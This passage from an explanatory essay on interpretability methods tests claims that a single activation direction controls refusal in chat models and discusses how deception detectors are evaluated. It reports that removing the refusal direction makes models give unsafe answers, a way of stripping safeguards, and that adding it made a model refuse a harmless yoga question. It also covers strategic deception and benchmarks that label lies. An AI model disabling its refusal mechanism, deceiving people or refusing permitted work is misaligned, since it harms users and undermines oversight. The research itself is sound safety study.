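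The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, which applied a general linear transformation to two coordinates after the rotation. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, such a map made feminine subjects favour plural verbs. A more worrying case involved carrying a one in two-digit addition, a reasonable variable to look for in Llama 3.1 8B. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't carry, successfully swapping the carry variable changes the answer from 91 to 81. The map achieved this where plain rotations had failed. But one diagonal of its two coordinates separated the sums that carry from those that don't, while the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by ten.

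Removing both coordinates reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%, so the model barely depends on these two coordinates. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and carrying is related to the tens digit in a way that gender isn't related to verb number. A follow-up provides better evidence, because maps there linked the same carry signal to changes of amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition does.

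### Complexity, new inputs and theory

Another option is to report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested, only maps with four or eight layers fitted well before the model was trained, while maps with one or two layers caught up later. So the simplest map that works seems to reflect what the model has learned. But there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear results for Pythia, but admitted they couldn't formally justify this.

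Testing on new kinds of input, as Geiger and colleagues recommend, shows more clearly whether the score comes from the model or the mapping. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still fitted perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. This difference hadn't shown up on an ordinary held-out set, because its sentences were new but the names in them weren't. Since held-out sets can differ this much, a score should come with a description of what was new in the test data.

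A parasite feature could still pass this test. If the model records the gender of a new noun in the usual way, the map will turn that record into an influence on the verb, as before.

Theory could exclude some of these cases in advance. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Salhan and Voudouris, 2025) proposes that linguistics should supply explicit, falsifiable constraints on alignment maps, with case studies from phonology and morphology. English grammar, for example, gives a reason to reject a map from gender to verb number. But a theory can show that a hypothesis is plausible without showing that the model works that way. Arithmetic gave a good reason to expect a carry variable, and the map that found one was probably still a parasite. Concepts like deception also lack a theory as well established as grammar.

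### Controls

Each remedy misses something, so a careful analyst runs several controls, using the same class of maps and the same amount of training for each.

She can repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores nearly as well, the original score isn't evidence that training produced the representation. She can also keep the trained network, shuffle the labels as in the control tasks for probes, and learn a new map. Arora and colleagues brought this control to causal abstraction in 2024. If she gets 0.95 with the real labels and 0.90 with the shuffled ones, the map can fit almost any labels. Joshi and colleagues compare this problem to testing many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

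Neither control is likely to expose a parasite feature, because a parasite depends on directions that the model learned for other purposes. A random copy lacks those directions, and shuffled labels don't match them. A better control is a decoy, which is a concept that the model clearly encodes but that shouldn't affect the answer, such as gender in a test of verb number. If the decoy scores as well as the real concept, the connection probably comes from the map.

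She should also check that swaps leave the network in states it normally visits, for instance by measuring how far each swapped state lies from the nearest ordinary one. In the example with "man" and "woman", the swap produces g = 0, which no sentence produces. But parasites in real models can pass this check too, because the swapped state may be normal for some other input, so it helps to look at where ordinary inputs lie before any swap. *Parasite Features* tested real agreement between subject and verb and found that singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce "is" and "are". In the parasitic cases, all the sentences started in a region where the intervention changed nothing, and only the map moved them out of it.

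A degree of fit therefore means something only if the researcher names the class of maps and a baseline. The network trained to follow the "and"-first algorithm fits the other algorithm to 0.75 with linear maps and to nearly 1 with non-linear ones, and neither number is the real degree. An informative report, with invented figures, might read: "A rotation that swaps 8 of 512 dimensions had an IIA of 0.90 on new sentences and 0.86 on sentences with new names. The same procedure scored 0.54 with random weights, 0.57 with shuffled labels and 0.71 for a decoy concept." Readers should compare the 0.90 with the decoy's 0.71, not with chance.

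## Telling a graded representation from a noisy measurement

A direction can pass all these controls and still average only 0.7 on some set of inputs. The model might be in the same in-between state on every input, or it might be fully in one state on 70% of them and fully in the other on the rest. The spread of positions along the direction distinguishes these cases. If positions run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

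We can't tell from an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.7 whether the representation is graded or the measurement is noisy. Each swap counts only as a success or a failure, and swaps of a graded state close to the point where the output changes would also succeed on some inputs and fail on others. A network computes essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text, so readings vary because the inputs differ in wording, topic and anything else that affects the position along the direction.

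Linguists have similarly argued for decades about whether people's knowledge of grammar comes in degrees, as their judgements of sentences do.

### How people rate sentences

Grammaticality depends only on the rules of a language, whereas acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to a speaker. Linguists can measure only acceptability, which also depends on factors such as how plausible the sentence is and how hard it is to follow. Many sentences fall between fully acceptable and fully unacceptable, a finding known as gradient acceptability.

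The simplest way to measure acceptability is a rating scale, often from 1 to 7. In magnitude estimation, people compare each sentence with a reference sentence and give it a number in proportion, so a sentence that sounds twice as good gets twice the number. In a forced choice, they just pick the better of two sentences. Some people rate everything generously, so researchers usually convert ratings into z-scores:

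z = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, used forced choices between pairs to rank all 120 orders of the five words in Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence. They collected four answers for each of the 7,140 pairs and calculated ratings with the Elo system for ranking chess players, counting each answer as a match. Three other orders got higher ratings than the original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

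### Does graded acceptability mean graded grammar?

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, argue that knowledge of grammar can itself be graded. To get sentences of varying quality, they used Google Translate to translate English sentences from a large corpus into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back. Including the originals, they had 2,500 test sentences. People judged how natural these sounded by answering yes or no, by choosing from four options, or, for a tenth of the sentences, by moving a slider.

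The average ratings were nearly the same whichever method people used, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, so averaged yes-or-no answers look about as graded as averaged slider positions. Lau and colleagues therefore also plotted the individual slider ratings, and found many in the middle of the scale. But people might choose the middle just because it is available, as they do when they rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. To check, the researchers had people use the same slider to rate how even or odd 21 numbers were, and how fat or thin the people in 50 pictures were. Hardly anyone chose the middle for numbers, but many did for body weight, and the sentence ratings looked more like those for body weight.

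This is good evidence that the middle ratings aren't just an effect of the slider. It is weaker evidence that the raters had a graded property in mind, because almost nobody is unsure whether 4 is even. A stricter test would use a yes-or-no property that people are often unsure about, such as whether 391 is prime (it isn't, since 17 × 23 = 391). If raters left the slider in the middle for that too, a middle rating could just mean the rater was unsure.

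Lau and colleagues accept that graded acceptability doesn't prove that grammar is graded. Their main argument is that statistical models of language can predict the ratings fairly well, once they correct for the fact that long sentences and rare words lower a sentence's probability. One such correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio:

SLOR = [ log P(sentence) − log P(its words separately) ] / length

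Traditional grammars sort sentences into two classes, and nobody had combined one with a theory of sentence processing that predicted the ratings as well.

Sprouse and colleagues replied that graded ratings are to be expected if a two-valued grammar is only one of several influences on people's judgements. They tested the statistical measure, SLOR, on sentences from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook. It explained 13% to 15% of the variance in average ratings for the journal sentences and 27% to 31% for the textbook sentences. A two-valued label, recording whether the original author had marked the sentence as bad, explained 61% and 75% respectively. Yet when they plotted the average ratings in order, the ratings rose smoothly, with no visible break between good and bad sentences. A smooth curve of averages is therefore compatible with a two-valued variable that explains most of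 the variance.

The comparison is less decisive than these figures suggest. As Sprouse and colleagues say, it is somewhat circular, because the authors' marks were also judgements of acceptability. The statistical models tested were also weak by today's standards. One processed only three words at a time, and the other was a small recurrent network. Both differed from traditional grammars in being graded and in relying on the probabilities of word sequences instead of abstract rules. The second difference alone could explain their poor results.

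### Graded probabilities from a two-valued variable

A language model's output has the same ambiguity. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, which assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It assigns the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because the second sentence uses rarer words.

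Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain such cases with a model in which grammaticality has only two values. A speaker first picks a message *m*, then either expresses it correctly or makes an error, with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors at each step, the probabilities of the correct sentence and of a version with one particular error are roughly:

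P(correct) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(one error) ≈ ε(1 − ε)/K × P(m)

The correct version of a message is K/ε times as likely as the faulty version, whatever the message. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the correct version is 1,000 times as likely. But if one message is 10,000 times as likely as another, the faulty version of the common message is still ten times as likely as the correct version of the rare one. If such sentences were pooled, their probabilities would form a continuum, although each sentence is either grammatical or not.

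The results fit this account. When Hu and colleagues compared closely matched pairs of sentences, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences, no score based on probability ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. So a researcher can't infer a graded internal state from a graded output, and has to look inside the model.

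### Sentences with a blocked question

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) did this in *Causal Drawbridges* for a construction that people accept to very different degrees. In "I know what she saw", the word "what" stands for the thing she saw, so there is a gap after "saw" where the object would normally go. According to a well-known rule, English doesn't allow such a gap in only one of two phrases joined by "and". The rule explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, but "I know what she looked down and saw" also breaks it and sounds fine. Many other examples fall in between.

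The human ratings came from Fergus and colleagues (2025), who had 442 people rate 46 such phrases from 1 to 7, with about 20 people rating each phrase. Boguraev and Mahowald turned 33 of the phrases into templates to produce many sentences per phrase by changing the opening words and the subject.

They measured how strongly a model expects a gap by using surprisal, S, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. After "I know what she looked down and saw", a full stop leaves a gap, while "the" starts to fill it. After "I know that she looked down and saw", the sentence needs an object, so "the" is the better continuation. The score compares all four combinations:

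score = [S("the" after "what") − S("the" after "that")] − [S(full stop after "what") − S(full stop after "that")]

A high score means that "what" leads the model to predict a gap. GPT-2 scored 6.75 for "looked down and saw", which people rated 6.29, and 0.37 for "picked strawberries and wrote", which people rated 1.89. Across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between scores and human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

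Boguraev and Mahowald then examined three of the smaller models with distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from swaps between inputs. They learned directions that control the gap in simple sentences, such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got". Swaps along these directions also worked on the phrases with "and", and worked better for phrases with higher scores. This suggests that the models process these phrases with their ordinary mechanism for questions, but that something blocks this mechanism to varying degrees.

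To find what causes the blocking, they learned a new direction from extreme cases only. They took eight phrases that both people and models clearly accept and eight that both clearly reject, and held out two of each. Using the other twelve, they searched for a direction along which copying the value from an acceptable phrase would make a model treat an unacceptable one as acceptable. They then measured where all 33 phrases fell along it, using 100 sentences for each phrase.

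The direction was trained only to separate the two extremes, so it didn't have to place middling phrases between them, let alone in the right order. But a phrase's average position along the direction correlated strongly with the model's own score and, at most of the places checked, with the human ratings. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model's internal state is graded.

### What a high correlation can hide

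The correlation included the 16 extreme phrases, which can make it high by themselves. Suppose eight phrases score 0 on both acceptability and position, eight score 1 on both, and the other 17 are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 on each measure, with no relation between the two. The overall correlation is still about 0.9, even though position doesn't predict which of the 17 middling phrases are more acceptable. The correlation for the middling phrases alone would be more informative.

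Averages could also hide all-or-nothing states. A phrase with an average position of 0.5 might have all 100 of its sentences near 0.5, or half near 0 and half near 1. The second is somewhat implausible here, because the sentences for a phrase differ only in details such as the subject, which shouldn't flip the model between two opposite states. A histogram of the individual sentences would show which is true. Averages can mislead in practice. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested one direction for grammaticality on 67 sets of sentences. On the sets where it failed, accuracy was around 50%, so a model's overall accuracy partly reflected how many sets the direction worked on at all.

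A more serious problem is that the direction may track something simpler than acceptability. All eight unacceptable training phrases have an object in their first half, as in "baked cookies and won", and none of the acceptable ones do, so a direction that encoded only whether the first verb has an object would separate the two groups perfectly. Another sign is that swaps already had some effect at the first verb, before the model had processed the second. A simple classifier using only standard word vectors for the first half of the phrase also sorted all 16 correctly. Boguraev and Mahowald say they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

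They also placed 100,000 fragments of old books along one of GPT-2's directions. Fragments like "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable end, and lists like "meat and bread" fell near the other. They suggest that the model represents "and" differently when the word links stages of one event than when it just joins two things. But the same experiment shows that every text gets some position along a direction, so a text in the middle may have nothing to do with the concept.

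To separate acceptability from the presence of an object, a researcher could collect ratings for phrases that break the pattern. For example, "grabbed a pen and wrote" has an object in its first half but may well allow a gap, while "sneezed and painted" has none but probably sounds worse. She could also train on phrases like these. Li and Kim did something similar for probability in 25 models, learning the direction from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, so their direction didn't reflect probability alone.

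Li and Kim also removed other directions from the grammaticality direction, as ablation removes a direction from an activation. Removing an average direction for properties such as plausibility and truth barely changed accuracy. Removing the average of 26 other grammaticality directions reduced accuracy to chance, which shows that the method can erase a property when it is present.

### A procedure for other concepts

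Researchers could adapt the test with middling cases to other concepts. The procedure proposed below uses requests to a chat model as an example. The requests range from ones like "How does a door lock work?" to ones like "How do I open my neighbour's lock without her noticing?"

1. **Collect and rate the requests.** Several people rate each request for harmfulness from 1 to 7, and the researcher keeps their individual ratings. She labels two kinds of middling request separately. "How do I open a lock without the key?" is ambiguous, because it could be innocent or not, while "How do I talk my way out of a parking fine I deserve?" is mildly harmful whoever asks.

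2. **Learn the direction from the extremes.** She uses only plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests, matched for topic, length and phrasing, and tests the direction on extremes that she held back. She then rescales it so that the harmless group averages 0 and the harmful group averages 1. If *r* is the direction, and m₀ and m₁ are the two groups' average values of x · r, the position of a request is:

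 t = (x · r − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

3. **Plot single cases.** She writes, say, 50 paraphrases of each middling request and plots all their positions. If the extreme groups each have a standard deviation of *s*, a steady in-between state should have about the same spread. If a share *p* of the paraphrases are fully on and the rest fully off, the standard deviation should be √(s² + p(1 − p)). With *s* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.5, that is 0.54 instead of 0.2. The histogram itself may not show two peaks if *s* is much larger, because two equal bell curves merge into one when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart.

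4. **Correlate within the middle.** She checks whether positions follow the human ratings among middling requests alone.

5. **Run the controls.** She repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, and with training requests in which an obvious cue, such as alarming vocabulary, points the wrong way. She also measures texts that aren't requests at all, like weather reports. If they land at 0.5 too, a position of 0.5 doesn't show that a request is half harmful.

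6. **Add the missing context.** "I'm locked out of my own flat" should move the ambiguous request towards 0. If the request about the parking fine stays in the middle whatever innocent context she adds, its position more likely reflects a degree of harm than uncertainty about the asker.

7. **Intervene with middling values.** She takes the position of a middling request and gives it to a harmless one:

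 x_new = x + (t_middling − t_harmless)(m₁ − m₀) r

She repeats this with positions from many requests and records how the probability of refusal changes. This shows whether the model uses the in-between values.

The last step matters because later layers may not preserve a graded state. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, illustrates this with the sigmoid, a function that many neural networks have used between layers:

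σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function can pass on a graded value or act almost like a switch, depending on the size of its input. Raising the input from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the output from 0.38 to 0.62, but raising it from 5.5 to 6.5 changes the output by less than 0.003. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe language models as embedding linguistic structures in a continuous geometry, but activations in a continuous space can form two tight clusters.

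The table shows how the researcher could interpret the main outcomes for a request that people rate as mildly harmful, provided the direction has passed the controls for surface cues.

| Positions of its paraphrases | Effect of intermediate values on refusal | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0.5 | Refusal becomes gradually more likely | A graded state that the model uses as such |
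| Close to 0.5 | Little change up to some value, then a jump | A graded state that later layers turn into a yes or no |
| Some near 0, others near 1 | Either of these | An all-or-nothing state that depends on wording |
| Close to 0.5, like unrelated texts | Either of these | The direction may not apply to this request |

Even the gradual change in the first row may come from averaging. If each harmless request jumps from compliance to refusal at a different value, the average over many requests will still rise smoothly, so the researcher should plot a separate curve for each request. She should also repeat the measurements at several layers, since a state that is graded in one layer may be all-or-nothing a few layers later.

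## Applying the tests to refusal

The claim that a single direction controls refusal suits these tests well, because researchers have spent two years checking it on other models, languages and kinds of refusal. Some parts of the claim have held up much better than others.

### The original experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at every token that the chat format adds after the user's text, which gave them many candidate directions. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least.

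The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, refusals dropped and the models gave unsafe answers. On 100 harmless instructions, the models rarely refused until the researchers added the direction. In one example, Gemma 7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether replies were safe.

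Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but another of their results casts doubt on "necessary". On a different set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt (a set of standing instructions). For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it). So Llama 2 seems to have some way of avoiding harmful answers that doesn't depend on this direction.

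### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to explain the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which sorts questions by the evidence needed to answer them. In the table, *h* stands for the activations at some layer and *y* for whether the model refuses. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

| Level | Question | What the evidence permits | What it doesn't permit |
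|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? p(y \| h) ≠ p(y) | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to some value change refusal? p(y \| do(h := h′)) | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that the model wrongly answered, what change would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same holds for other inputs |

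The original experiments intervened on the direction by adding and removing it, so they show that changing it changes refusal on requests like the ones tested. They support calling the direction "sufficient" if that means only that adding it is enough to cause refusals.

Joshi and colleagues treat "necessary" as the counterfactual claim that the reply to a given prompt would have been different without the component. A researcher can get closer to testing this in a language model than in a hospital patient, because she can rerun the same prompt with one change. Arditi and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so chance didn't affect the comparison. But a researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed. Removing a direction at every layer also removes anything else that lies along it. And even if every refusal disappears, removing another direction might have the same effect.

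### Several directions

Other directions do have that effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal while leaving other replies unchanged, instead of computing them from averages. They also searched for whole regions of such directions, called cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below 0

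where the vectors *b* are perpendicular to each other. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in a cone got weaker, especially in small models. So the number of dimensions depends partly on how weak an effect one accepts.

Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction often reduced how strongly later activations expressed another, so they searched for pairs where removing either direction left the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that were independent in this sense and had much more effect than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that they act on different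 parts of the mechanism.

This is strong evidence against a unique refusal direction, but weaker evidence about which directions the model normally uses, since the search selects directions for their effects. Text inputs alone could move the model's activations along at least one of the independent directions, so that direction isn't purely a product of intervention. All the directions came from training on the same kind of example replies, which the researchers had generated using the averaged direction, so more varied examples might reveal others.

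The averaged direction isn't specific to refusal either. Removing it lowered all seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a trained direction lowered it to 56.7.

Refusal also seems to have a shared component plus others that vary with the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues' 11 directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories eliminated 81.1% of refusals in Gemma 2, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 87.1% in Qwen. Removing the best direction from a single category eliminated 14.1%, 39.1% and 73.5% in the same models. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that the model declined for other reasons, such as missing information.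 *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) likewise reports redundancy among the features behind refusal.

### Judging harm and refusing

Since the original method compares harmful with harmless instructions, its direction could reflect harmfulness instead of refusal, and the two usually occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by studying harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

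At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these exceptions resembled those for other instructions that were equally harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's closing tokens, they resembled those for instructions that got the same response. So harm is easier to detect at the earlier position and refusal at the later one. Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

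Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

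The bomb result shows that the refusal direction doesn't make the model represent a request as harmful. But it also raises doubt about whether "refusal" is the right name. In a comment on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that a true refusal would be declining to answer, not answering "No". One of the researchers replied that the direction may simply trigger words of refusal, and called its name mainly a functional description. So a researcher has to say whether "refusal" means declining a request or producing words that people use to decline.

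The evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is also uneven across models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the question about harm and found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% in one experiment but none in another that used random directions of matching size as a control.

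### Other languages

Wang and co-authors created PolyRefuse, a data set of harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. They reported in 2025 that refusal directions transfer almost perfectly between languages in which a model reliably refuses. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

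When a model already complies with 92% of prompts, removing a direction can't raise compliance much further. Ivanova therefore measured the share of the remaining gap that each intervention closed:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The English and Belarusian directions closed 56% to 100% of the gap in most cases, but the Belarusian direction closed only 13% in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had almost no effect, or the opposite effect, on prompts in those two languages. Ivanova concludes that they don't work reliably on any language and that "universality is graded rather than binary".

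The conclusion about Tajik seems too strong. The Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 72%, which gives a Δ of about 0.63. Δ is also very sensitive when compliance starts high, since a change of one percentage point from a starting level of 92% shifts it by 0.125.

The results in Bashkir and Tajik are probably weak because a difference between averages captures refusal only if the model refuses one group of prompts and accepts the other. Qwen accepted nearly all the Tajik prompts, so the averages would differ mainly in subject matter. But adding the English direction to Tajik prompts lowered compliance from 92% to 43%, so the model can refuse in Tajik, though it seldom does without that addition.

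### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out a chain of thought before they reply, so they can decide to refuse after the prompt has ended. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this in four open models with 1,946 prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain, and scored how far each reply complied. In all four models, replies to the same prompt varied considerably less when they followed the same chain of thought, so the chain affects whether the model refuses.

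Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Removing it also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The direction seems harder to separate from other abilities in these four models.

### A causal model of refusal

Without its variable for the topic, the causal model of refusal sketched earlier has three variables. *H* is 1 if the model judges the request harmful, *D* is 1 if it decides to refuse, and *Y* is 1 if the reply declines the request:

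harm judged (H) → decision to refuse (D) → output (Y)

D = H, Y = D

This is a simplification. It omits other reasons for refusing, and a reasoning model needs another variable for its chain of thought.

Steering gives the most support to the arrow from *D* to *Y*. The original experiments changed the proposed *D* in 13 models, and refusals changed as predicted. But none of the experiments described here copied *D* from one ordinary request to another and checked the reply.

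The evidence for the arrow from *H* to *D* is mixed. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that removing a harm direction lowered refusal rates in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which normally refused 94.5% and 93.0% of the time. The drop was substantial at one selected layer but only 5 to 8 percentage points at an early or late layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model that detects harm in its middle layers and produces refusals in late ones, along nearly perpendicular directions. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, caused a change that faded before the output. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that couples the harm and refusal directions, which would strengthen this arrow.

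Reblitz-Richardson tested the same arrow by interchange, using matched requests such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Swapping activations between the two moves the model along its refusal direction. The test then limits the swap to the top *k* directions of a subspace that encodes moral content:

R(k) = effect of the limited swap / effect of the full swap

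In OLMo-3 7B, with 42 pairs, R(k) for refusal was 0.27 at *k* = 3 and 0.24 at *k* = 16. For a moral judgement about the same requests, R(k) rose from 0.46 to 0.66. Swapping a single harm direction gave 0.33 for refusal. So the model's judgement of harm seems to affect refusal, but about three-quarters of the effect on refusal in this test comes from outside the moral subspace. The difference between refusal and moral judgement is less certain, because a 95% interval for a related comparison included zero.

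The result was different in Llama 3.1 8B. The moral subspace accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and the harm direction alone for 0.59, so refusal in that model seems to depend on moral content broader than harm. Removing the refusal direction also reduced Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but OLMo-3's only from 75% to 73%. For Qwen2.5 7B, 19 pairs were too few to settle the question. The swap experiments measured movement along the refusal direction, not actual refusals, so they test the arrow from *H* to *D* but not the one from *D* to *Y*.

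| Arrow | Steering or ablation | Interchange |
|---|---|---|
| Harm judged → decision to refuse | Works in several models, but died out in a multilingual one | Partial effect in OLMo-3, stronger in Llama 3.1 |
| Decision to refuse → output | Strong in the 13 original models, less reliable in reasoning models | Not tested |
| Harm judged → output, bypassing the decision | Not tested | Not tested |
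| Other reasons → decision to refuse | Refusals for other reasons partly survive removal of the safety direction | Not tested |

Testing the third arrow would mean changing *H* while holding *D* fixed. If refusals still changed, the model would have another route from harm to output.

To test the arrow from *D* to *Y*, a researcher could repeat the earlier swap into a request for a bread recipe, but take the activations from a harmless request that the model refuses, such as "How do I kill a frozen computer program?" For that request, *H* should be 0 and *D* should be 1. After the swap, the model should refuse to give the recipe if the activations carry the decision, and give it as usual if they carry only the judgement of harm.

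### An assessment of the claim

The obvious baseline for assessing a refusal direction is the unmodified model. But adding any large vector might disrupt replies, so *Risk and Refusal* (2026) also compares refusal directions with random ones of the same size. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) includes a stricter control, a direction computed from two sets of harmless inputs, to test whether the method would find an equally effective direction when the inputs don't differ in harmfulness.

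The table assesses the original claim that a single direction mediates refusal.

| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Concept | Declining harmful requests, usually identified by stock phrases |
| Map | One linear direction per model, computed from averages and selected for its effects |
| Measure | Change in the refusal rate after adding or removing the direction, with no interchange intervention accuracy |
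| Baseline | The unmodified model in the main comparison, with stricter controls in later studies |
| Range of inputs | 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions in the main tests, on 13 open chat models |
| Known failures | Llama 2 with its system prompt, refusals for other reasons, directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts, and side effects on truthfulness and reasoning |

"The model has a refusal direction" is true of the 13 original models if it means that changing one direction can raise or lower refusals on ordinary requests. If it means that no other direction can do this, it is false for the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models in which Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions. It is also false if it means that one direction accounts for every kind of refusal.

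It is still unclear whether these models normally rely on the direction when they refuse, because steering shows only that the direction can control the output. It is also unclear whether the claim applies to leading proprietary models, since all of these experiments used open-weight models.

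## Applying the tests to deception

A reader can usually tell from a reply whether a model refused. Whether the model deceived someone also depends on what it believes and what it aims to bring about, and the reply may reveal neither. For example, the reply "I do not know" is a lie if the chatbot knows the answer and honest otherwise. So when researchers label examples to score a deception probe, they are already making a claim about the inside of the model.

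### Why the labels are uncertain

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples needed to show that a detector works. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

Misleading behaviour can be a reflex rather than a plan. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. One test is whether it stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also acting on reflex. To tell a reflex from a plan, a researcher has to find out what the model would do in other situations.

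Role-play is another source of doubt. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about snapping to attention, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

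Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, ordinary questioning rarely got it to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. A researcher who labels a statement a lie whenever it contradicts what the model says elsewhere would wrongly label Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie.

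Even factual labels can be unreliable. One part of Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) gives a model hazardous multiple-choice questions and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under a harmless framing. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used another model to check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with the key on 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but some of the replies labelled lies are probably correct answers.

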